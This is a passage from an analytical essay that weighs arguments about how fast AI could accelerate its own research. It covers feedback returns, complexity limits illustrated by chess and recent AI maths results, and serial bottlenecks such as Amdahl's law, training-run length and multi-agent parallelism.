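Feedback multiplies the resulting growth. Suppose a 1% increase in research labour eventually improves software by r%. The better software supplies r% more labour, which improves software by another r²%, and so on. The sum 1 + r + r² + ... equals 1/(1 − r), so feedback doubles growth if r is 0.5 and makes it five times as fast if r is 0.8. Here r measures only the returns to labour, and experiment compute is treated separately.

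Davidson's quick best guess is a research speed-up of 3.3. If software and computing power each account for half of progress, the progress speed-up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1. This speed-up lasts as long as computing power keeps growing at the same rate, whereas a one-off rise in effort gives only a head start. The estimate becomes very sensitive to r as r approaches 1. For example, raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the feedback factor.

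### Extending the condition on r

The condition r > 1 assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities to measure:

r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

Each gain is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The score rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. Progress then keeps accelerating on its own if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

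The actual gain was probably smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, the gain would be only about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

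That conclusion depends heavily on r. The threshold falls from 15% to about 8% per point at Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models, which the reported fourfold gain would just meet, but it rises to about 19% at the chess estimate of 0.83. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models could be adding more per point.

Cunningham and colleagues add two qualifications. More capable AI earns money that can buy chips and data, and this second feedback loop could sustain an acceleration even when the software loop alone is too weak. An acceleration could be brief if AI improves only some parts of the training process. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of its possible efficiency, better code can at most double that efficiency.

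Tadepalli divides r differently, into separate returns to research effort for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress, while rapid gains in capability alone spread the same chips over more tasks, with less computing power for each.

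This makes an explosion harder to achieve than the single condition suggests. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Across 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, efficiency passes the threshold in 56% of cases and capability in 85%, but both pass in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating that 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of cases, which makes it the more likely obstacle. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

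The capability estimate is weakly supported. Tadepalli infers the share of research that AI can do from METR's time horizons and from how working hours are split between short and long tasks. At the central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. But this figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research. The model also leaves out AI with better research judgment than any human, which could speed up progress, and shortages of experiment compute, which could slow it down.

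## The view that hard problems absorb most of the added computing power

Another argument for small gains is based on the difficulty of the problems themselves. On some problems, a computer a thousand times as powerful can solve only slightly larger cases. If designing better AI is a problem of this kind, a huge increase in computing power might produce very little progress.

### What a thousandfold increase buys

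Suppose a program must choose yes or no for each of n items, and has no better method than trying every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra item doubles the work. A computer that can check a trillion combinations in the time available can handle about 40 items, and one that is 1,000 times as powerful can handle about 50. In general, if a problem of size n takes b^n steps, multiplying computing power by m raises the largest manageable n by log(m)/log(b), however large n already is.

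| Steps needed for size n | Example | Effect of 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| n | reading a list once | 1,000 times the size |
| n² | comparing every pair of items | 32 times the size |
| n³ | making a weather grid finer in three dimensions | 10 times the size |
| 2^n | trying every yes-or-no combination | 10 more items |
| 35^n | looking n moves ahead in chess | 2 more moves |

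The chess figure assumes about 35 legal moves per position and counts each player's turn as one move. Good programs skip lines of play that a competent opponent would never allow. In the ideal case, this pruning reduces the number of positions to its square root. Searching one move further then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35, so a thousandfold increase in computing power adds four moves instead of two.

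Ideal pruning increases search depth far more than extra hardware does here. More computing power adds to the reachable depth, whereas a smaller branching factor b multiplies it. With a billion positions to examine, a full search looks 5.8 moves ahead and an ideally pruned one looks 11.7. With a thousand times the hardware, the full search would reach only 7.8.

### Exponential computing, linear gains

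In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithmic efficiency had improved exponentially.

Felten then asked what would happen if designing AI were like chess. If the rate at which machines improve is proportional to the logarithm of their intelligence, then after time T their intelligence grows like T log T, only slightly faster than linear growth. For example, if intelligence I starts at 2 and grows at log₂(I) units a year, it takes about 125 years to reach 1,024. If growth started at the same rate but were instead proportional to I, it would take 12.5 years. Felten thought nobody could know whether machine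 design follows the chess pattern, but he found it very plausible.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) looks for the same pattern in five fields. It uses records of computing power and performance, some going back to the 1950s, to fit a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Variation explained | Observations |
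|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | average temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The US weather agency NOAA, for example, increased its computing power by an average of 48% a year. A tenfold increase therefore took about six years, and it made three-day forecasts a third of a degree more accurate. Accuracy can keep improving at that pace while computing gets exponentially cheaper. Once computing stops getting cheaper, each further third of a degree will cost ten times as much as the last, so Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow.

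The chess and weather results are the most convincing. Only five protein-folding entries had usable figures for computing power, and one of them was DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which also used a new method. For oil, Thompson and colleagues dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because the data were too few or too erratic, leaving only BP. They also had to remove a trend of 14 percentage points a year because the easy wells were running out. BP's computing power rose over the same years, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the dwindling supply of easy wells.

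Algorithms improved alongside hardware in every field, so these correlations probably overstate how much of the gains came from computing power. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on a 1994 personal computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. They respond that engineers in these fields test the effect of computing power directly. NOAA, for instance, lets a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours to see whether a faster computer would help.

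### Linear on which scale?

A straight line on the Elo scale is not a straight line in games won, because Elo is already logarithmic. By definition, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds (strictly, a ratio of expected scores, with a draw counting as half a win). At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power C,

odds of winning ∝ C^(242/400), or about C^0.6.

With ten times the computing power, the program is therefore a 4 to 1 favorite against its old version. With a thousand times, it is a 65 to 1 favorite, which is an expected score of 98.5%, but it searches only two to four moves deeper. The odds, the expected score and the search depth all describe the improvement correctly, and the person using the program has to decide which one matters.

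Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by converting a multiplier into years. The computing power that chess programs used grew 38% a year from 1957 to 2019, so a thousandfold jump puts a program 21 years ahead of the trend, whether one measures strength in moves, rating points or odds. The jump is worth fewer years if better algorithms produced some of the gains in playing strength. Logarithmic returns also don't weaken the effect of a lasting acceleration. If computing power grew twice as fast, ratings would rise twice as fast.

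The choice of scale matters again when the AI's output feeds back into AI research. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, as with chess ratings, equal gains in points take equal multiples of effective compute. An explosion is still possible on such a scale. At the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for r = 1, a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5, so effort would grow nearly in proportion to compute. Felten's equation instead makes the machine's research output proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence adds the same amount. This corresponds to an r close to zero in the growth equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess, because they measured how efficiently programs use computing power rather than their ratings.

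Felten showed from the chess record that exponential inputs need not produce an explosion, but AI research may not behave the same way. Whether it does depends on how much more research a slightly more capable AI can do.

### Naam's case

The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to AI design in two essays, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need N² steps for a problem of size N. Naam argued by analogy that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

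The 70% appears to come from a square root. A designer with twice the ability can solve an N² problem √2 times as large, and √2 is about 70% of 2. But by that rule, the original team at level 1 could have built only a level-1 AI. If the team built a level-2 AI, the rule has to be that a designer of intelligence I produces a successor of intelligence 2√I. The next AIs then reach 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, with smaller gains each time, and the series approaches 4. In the follow-up essay, Naam assumed that an AI at level 1 could build one at level 2, and reported that almost any non-linear difficulty led to this kind of convergence.

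Gwern objects that the convergence depends on fixed computing resources. An AI could also copy itself, so a successor would never have to be worse. If research effort is intelligence multiplied by computing power, ten times the hardware raises the limit in this example from 4 to 40. Intelligence then grows in proportion to hardware, which would be a very large effect but not an explosion.

In the more recent *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) concludes from measurements that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He also says he could be wrong, as forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

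One way to turn this into a speed-up is to assume that each improvement produces a further improvement between a tenth and a fifth as large. Davidson's feedback formula, 1/(1 − r), then gives a total 1.11 to 1.25 times the original improvement, so most progress would still come from outside the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be, which is a much smaller shortfall. But those figures rely on a productivity estimate that is probably too high, so the two analyses may be closer than they seem.

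*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) restates the evidence that hard problems absorb most of the added computing power. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, doubling token use produces about 7% more experiments. Training and longer thinking also show steep diminishing returns, and Anthropic reports that it has needed more powerful AI just to maintain the pace of progress.

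The token figures are weaker evidence than they appear because an experiment count doesn't measure how ambitious the experiments were, and a shortage of computing power to run them could have kept the count low however good the AI's ideas were. But the figures do show that token use isn't a measure of research output.

Another way to use computing power is to run more AIs at once. Naam finds that additional agents, meaning copies of a model working in parallel, mostly help a group solve problems sooner. They do much less to help it solve harder problems, and that gain may stop altogether. This limit is separate from the one on problems that cannot be split among processors. Naam acknowledges that the experimental data are thin.

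### Replies from practice

Gwern reconstructs the general argument in steps and disputes each one. According to the argument, most tasks that need intelligence belong to hard classes of problem. Nobody can solve large cases of such problems, so the best AI would solve only slightly larger cases than people do. Solving those cases would bring slightly greater rewards, which would have small long-term effects.

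Theorems about hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The traveling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method is fast for every list, yet researchers have found the exact best route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company has little reason to care about that gap. Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly does much better with barcodes on the floor.

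Gwern also replies that two programs with the same exponential growth in required computation can still differ in speed by several orders of magnitude, that an organization with more money can buy more hardware, and that small advantages can accumulate. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, reached a peak rating of 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. That gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in one game. If it wins 94% of games, it wins 99.8% of five-game matches. At Thompson and colleagues' rate, the 476-point gap corresponds to about 90 times the computing power.

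These replies are convincing against the claim that complexity theory prevents AI from greatly surpassing people. They are less useful for estimating how fast AI will improve, because a small edge decides the result in chess, whereas an AI looking for a better training method has no opponent to beat. Gwern concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about capabilities, and that anyone who wants to set limits on AI needs a detailed analysis linking computing resources to performance and then to consequences. Optimistic forecasts need the same kind of analysis.

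Three results that OpenAI published in October 2026 show how far the replies about approximation and better algorithms hold. One is a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique gives is NP-hard. Approximate answers can therefore be as hard to find as exact ones, though again only in the worst case.

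The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes a faster method for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The new method takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for a classic method from the 1970s. Ignoring constant factors, the new method can handle 102 numbers in the steps the older one needs for 100.

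The third result concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time for satisfiability problems grows exponentially. These problems ask whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes the hypothesis's refutation, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. The new algorithm's running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it remains an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size. An algorithm can thus avoid exponential growth in theory without making any real problem easier. In practice, most ways of avoiding it come from the approximation and special structure that Gwern describes.

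### Four thousand open problems

Mathematics should be a good test of the view that hard problems absorb computing power, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, as writing that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and that AI has already mastered both.

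On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, or about 6% of those attempted, and another 27% solved in special cases. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

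The results took little computation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent.

An exhaustive search could not have produced these proofs. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10^50 sequences to try. If good judgment narrows the options to an average of 1.2 per step, about 9,000 sequences remain. The model acquired this judgment in training, and the effect is the same as pruning in chess, but much stronger. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did not mostly look for easy refutations. The run is therefore strong evidence against the claim that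 exponential search prevents AI from solving important open problems.

It is much weaker evidence about the returns to computing power. OpenAI reported the average computation used for the successes, but not how the number of solved problems changed as the model thought for longer. Ten times the computation might have solved most of the other 3,600 problems or only a few dozen more. OpenAI's earlier announcement of a 45% success rate doesn't help, because success rates depend heavily on which problems one chooses. OpenAI also didn't report how much computation went into training the model's judgment, which we would need to work out how much mathematical ability a tenfold larger training run adds.

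The hardest problems apparently did absorb much more computing power than the rest. The most famous problem in the collection, the Riemann hypothesis, did not fit the three-hour pattern. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spread out, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that this result did not come from the standard procedure and infer that it took far more computation. A month earlier, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

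That didn't keep them out of reach for long. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The evening before, a dinner companion had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. The full proof came six weeks after the partial result. At a factor of 5 a year, the largest training runs grow only about 20% in that time, so growth in computing power can't explain much of the difference. Better models, better methods or a larger budget for this one problem must account for most of it, but nobody can tell how much each contributed without figures for the computation used.

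## The view that serial steps set the pace

Some researchers think AI development contains enough serial work to limit its pace, however many chips and AI researchers a company has. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the step before. A computer with 1,000 processors can perform 1,000 times as many operations a second as a computer with one, but it is faster only on work that splits into independent parts.

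### More processors and faster ones

Most growth in AI hardware adds parallel capacity. The computation used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, higher throughput per chip for 1.6, and more chips for the remaining 2.2 or so. The higher throughput also comes mostly from parallelism, since TSMC promises circuits at most 5% faster each year. Five years at these rates would multiply computation by about 3,000, but a chain of dependent steps would run only about 1.3 times as fast. Engineers can do somewhat better by shortening the delays between processors and memory.

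When each step of a project needs the result of the last, faster researchers shorten the project but additional researchers do not. If there are ten such steps and each takes a researcher one week, the project takes ten weeks. Ten copies of that researcher also take ten weeks, because only one can work at a time. A researcher who thinks and works ten times as fast finishes in one week. If the steps were independent, the ten copies would also finish in a week.

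A company with AI researchers can use its chips to run more copies or to run each copy faster. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a future in which ten H100 chips run either one AI researcher at 50 times human speed or 50 at human speed. They assume a severe penalty for duplicated work (λ), so that raising the number of researchers from 4,000 to 200,000 multiplies useful labour by only 50^0.3, or about 3.2. Extra speed carries no such penalty. Their best guess is that algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast at a company with 200,000 AI researchers, all as good as the best humans and running at 50 times human speed.

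### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 how much a job gains when only part of it gets faster. Let the job take a time of 1, and let a share p of it go k times faster. That part now takes p/k, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

| Share of the work that gets faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
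|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Averaging the speed-ups of the parts overstates the speed-up of the whole job. If half the work goes 10 times faster and half stays the same, the average is 5.5, but the whole job goes less than twice as fast because the unchanged half still takes half the old time. If 90% of the work goes 100 times faster and the rest stays the same, the average is about 90 and the true speed-up is 9.2.

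The average is the right calculation for some other questions. In the bakery example, recipes and flour each supplied half of the yearly improvement, independently of each other, so recipes that improved 10 times as fast would have made the bread improve 5.5 times as fast. John Gustafson made the related point in 1988 that people with more processors often take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A team that spends 10% of its time on serial work and gets 100 processors for the rest can do about 90 times as much work in the same time. A forecaster has to know whether p is a share of the time or a share of the progress before converting anything.

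The law also affects Greenblatt and Lifland's argument for their factor of 20. They imagine a company with a week for every year a normal company has, a fifth of the staff and nobody above average. They think it would make at most a tenth of the normal company's progress. If losing speed hurts that much, they argue, gaining speed should help about as much. Under Amdahl's law this doesn't follow. If 90% of the work depends on the researchers' speed, making them 50 times slower makes the job 45 times longer, while making them 50 times faster makes it only 8.5 times shorter.

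Greenblatt and Lifland reply by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. The aliens could raise the same doubt about the benefit of reaching human speed, and they would be wrong. In the example just given, work that depends on researchers' speed would take up 99.8% of the aliens' time, so doing that work 50 times faster would make their research 45 times faster. The reply shows that nobody can assume human researchers are near the point where speed stops helping, but it doesn't establish how far away they are, because that depends on how much of their time they spend waiting.

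Test results for teams of AI agents roughly follow Amdahl's law. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave one to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks. In the most parallel sets, 18 of the tasks were independent, so the law limits the speed-up to 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. The typical measured speed-up was 2.2. When 16 of the 20 tasks depended on one another, extra agents brought almost no gain. The shortfall in the parallel sets came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to the limit.

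Under Amdahl's law, extra workers never make things worse, but in practice they can. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent. These are differences in quality, not speed. Agents that share a budget each get less of it, and they lose information when they summarise their work for one another.

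### Problems that resist splitting

Some serial work can be reorganised to run in parallel. Adding a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps. A computer with enough processors can instead add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Computer scientists call a problem inherently serial if no such reorganisation exists.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines "inherently serial" problems using circuits of simple logic gates. A problem of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of log N and a width that grows no faster than a power of N. Any other problem is inherently serial. An easy Sudoku roughly illustrates a parallel problem, since many squares can be filled in independently. In a hard Sudoku, each square depends on others, so adding more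 solvers doesn't help much.

One proof concerns diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise over many steps. It shows that if every step uses a network of fixed depth, the model can solve only highly parallel problems, even with infinitely many steps. This holds for well-trained models whose output does not grow more complex with the problem. A second proof shows that in some specially constructed decision problems, even approximately optimal choices require serial computation.

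Liu and colleagues assume, as most computer scientists do, that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps are inherently serial, although nobody had proved this when they wrote. They conjecture that physical simulation, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering are among them. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine-learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. As evidence, they cite mathematics benchmarks on which one long chain of reasoning beat a vote among several shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total.

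Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most real examples or give a good enough approximation. The hypothesis also has little bearing on the exponential searches in the previous section, because the work of trying every combination can be split perfectly among processors.

A task that requires a minimum number of steps can still take less time if each step runs faster. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous AI researcher, argues that learning must be slow because each inference builds on earlier ones, and a system can skip steps only by reusing existing knowledge. A commenter replied with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which could go from the rules of chess to superhuman play in an afternoon. The chain of steps may have been long, but the computer went through it quickly,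 rediscovering theory that human players had needed centuries to develop.

### How long AI research has to wait

The longest wait in AI development is usually the training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading run at about three months, and an Epoch AI comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* gives up to 90 days for large runs such as Meta's Llama 3. Forethought puts the gap between frontier models at one to two years. If the gap is 18 months, made up of 15 months of research and then a three-month run, making research 10 times faster would cut the gap to 4.5 months, a speed-up of 4. Infinitely fast research would give a speed-up of only 6, because the run would still take three months.

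Companies can shorten the run, however, and faster research gives them a reason to. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that runs longer than 14 to 15 months would lose to runs that started later with better chips and algorithms. A simple version of the calculation takes a run of length L that must finish by a given date. Starting earlier gives more training time but worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the run achieves effective compute proportional to

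L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by 1.35. That makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 a year, and the longest sensible run 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 10 times as fast, the same formula would give about 32 days.

This matters for how much retraining would slow an AI that improves itself. Forethought assumes that AI software must double in efficiency about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, an AI company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace then doubles every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

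The delay is much larger if automation comes suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, software improves without limit after 5 months if the AIs can use each improvement immediately. With continual retraining, this takes 16 months if the first run lasted 100 days, and 10 months if it lasted 30. These simulations start with software progress about 10 times as fast as in 2025. At that speed, the formula above would already favour runs of about a month, so the smaller delays are more plausible if companies can split training among enough chips.

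Delays in moving data limit how far developers can split a training run across chips. A model trains on batches of data, and each update to the model starts from the result of the last. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. If a 90-day run needs a million updates, each must finish in under 8 seconds. Data passes through the network forwards and then backwards, so if there are 100 layers, each has about 39 milliseconds per pass. More chips shorten the arithmetic in each step, but signals still need time to travel within and between chips.

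Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated when data movement becomes a problem for a three-month training run. With the usual technology of 2024, chips spend much more time waiting for data in runs above about 10^28 FLOP. Faster connections that were already on sale could raise this threshold to 10^30, but delays would make a run above 10^31 infeasible. The largest known run as of mid-2025 used 5×10^26 FLOP. If that figure grows fivefold a year, it will reach 10^28 in 2027 and 10^31 in 2031. Data movement therefore limits future training runs more than it explains today's pace.

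Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on how much AI could speed up their field. Part of that time reflects a shortage of chips, since an experiment that takes a week on 100 chips might take a day on 700. Only the time that would remain with unlimited chips is serial, and the interviews don't separate it from the time caused by the shortage.

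*Pseudocode for the model*, a draft of a forecasting model, divides an experiment into design, programming, running and analysis. AI speeds up every stage except running, though closer monitoring can save some time there. Suppose design and programming take three weeks, the run two weeks and analysis one. If staff become 10 times as fast and the run still takes two weeks, the experiment takes 2.4 weeks instead of six, a 2.5-fold speed-up.

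### Ways around the waits

The draft model lets each team run up to three experiments at once, so staff can work on others while one runs. In the example, this lets staff without AI finish one experiment every four weeks. With AI, they finish three overlapping experiments every 2.4 weeks, five times as many per week, but the wait for any one result is only 2.5 times shorter. The team also needs five times as much computing power for experiments, and it must choose each experiment before it knows the results of the other two.

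When each experiment depends on the result of the last, a team can still run them all at once by covering every possible outcome. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results. Covering every branch takes 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, experiments. Running them all at once replaces ten rounds with one, so about 1,000 times the capacity makes the project 10 times faster. This works only if researchers can foresee the possible results and already know what they would try after each one.

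Reorganising the work can help more than adding agents. With 100 agents and 90% of a job divisible, doubling the number of agents raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6, while making 95% of the job divisible raises it to 16.8. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), which adds coordination overhead to Amdahl's law, also concludes that dividing tasks better and reducing communication overhead help far more than extra agents. In training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest larger batches, which would reduce the number of updates, and wider models with fewer layers, but they warn that both may be hard to achieve.

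Finding ways to divide work is itself a kind of technical progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that it has usually kept up with growth in research labour, so a lack of researchers and money has held technology back more than difficulty dividing the work. That difficulty may become a much more important limit if automation makes research labour grow extremely fast. A company could start running 200,000 AI researchers within weeks, while methods for running a laboratory of 4,000 people have had years to develop.

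Small experiments can also substitute for long ones. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent repeatedly edits training code and tests each change in a five-minute run. According to *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist*, the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night. AI companies already rely heavily on work before the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales among the main uses of the remaining compute.

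Short tests can mislead because some methods help only in large models. Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced came from such methods. A five-minute run could easily miss one of these, or favour a method that stops helping later. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing at several sizes and extrapolating, but they still need some long runs to check the extrapolation.

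### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows how far these methods can go without training runs to wait for. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a computer-checkable version took another 17 hours.

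If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years. The actual figure was probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem partway through. The speed-up is harder to calculate, since nobody knows how long one agent would have needed. Much of the work may have been duplicated or spent on approaches that failed. But the serial part can't have taken longer than 88 hours. That means at most 0.1% of the work was serial if one agent would have needed ten years, and at most 1% if it would have needed one year.

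The agents tried several branches at once. OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that called for a proof of smoothness and gave others versions that called for a breakdown. It encouraged different approaches, then used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 for each of the 10,000 agents.

Some steps still had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after they had solved it, and gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also switched those agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, so some of the speed may have come from better agents rather than more of them.

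The 88 hours also leave out years of human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa began in a 2021 dissertation and developed with Diego Córdoba. By 2023 they had shown that a version of the Euler equations can break down under a rough outside force, and the remaining step was to show the same for a smooth force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already pursuing that route with AI models, including OpenAI's, and had solved the Euler case with a smooth force before OpenAI began.

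It is disputed whether OpenAI's model benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour about them, and Buckmaster has questioned whether the model learned from the drafts they had put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If the model learned from the work which route was promising, the agents had fewer routes to search, and the run is weaker evidence that thousands of copies can replace a long chain of discoveries.

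Even so, it is strong evidence that many copies can finish a large piece of mathematics quickly once the groundwork exists. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* had made a more extreme prediction, that pure mathematics should advance more than 1,000 times as fast with a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, assuming it needs no other computation. In that case almost all of the work is thinking, so p is close to 1. AI researchers, however, have to test their ideas by training models, and one three-month run lasts about 25 times as long as the search for the Navier–Stokes proof.

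## The view that scarce computing power for experiments caps the gain

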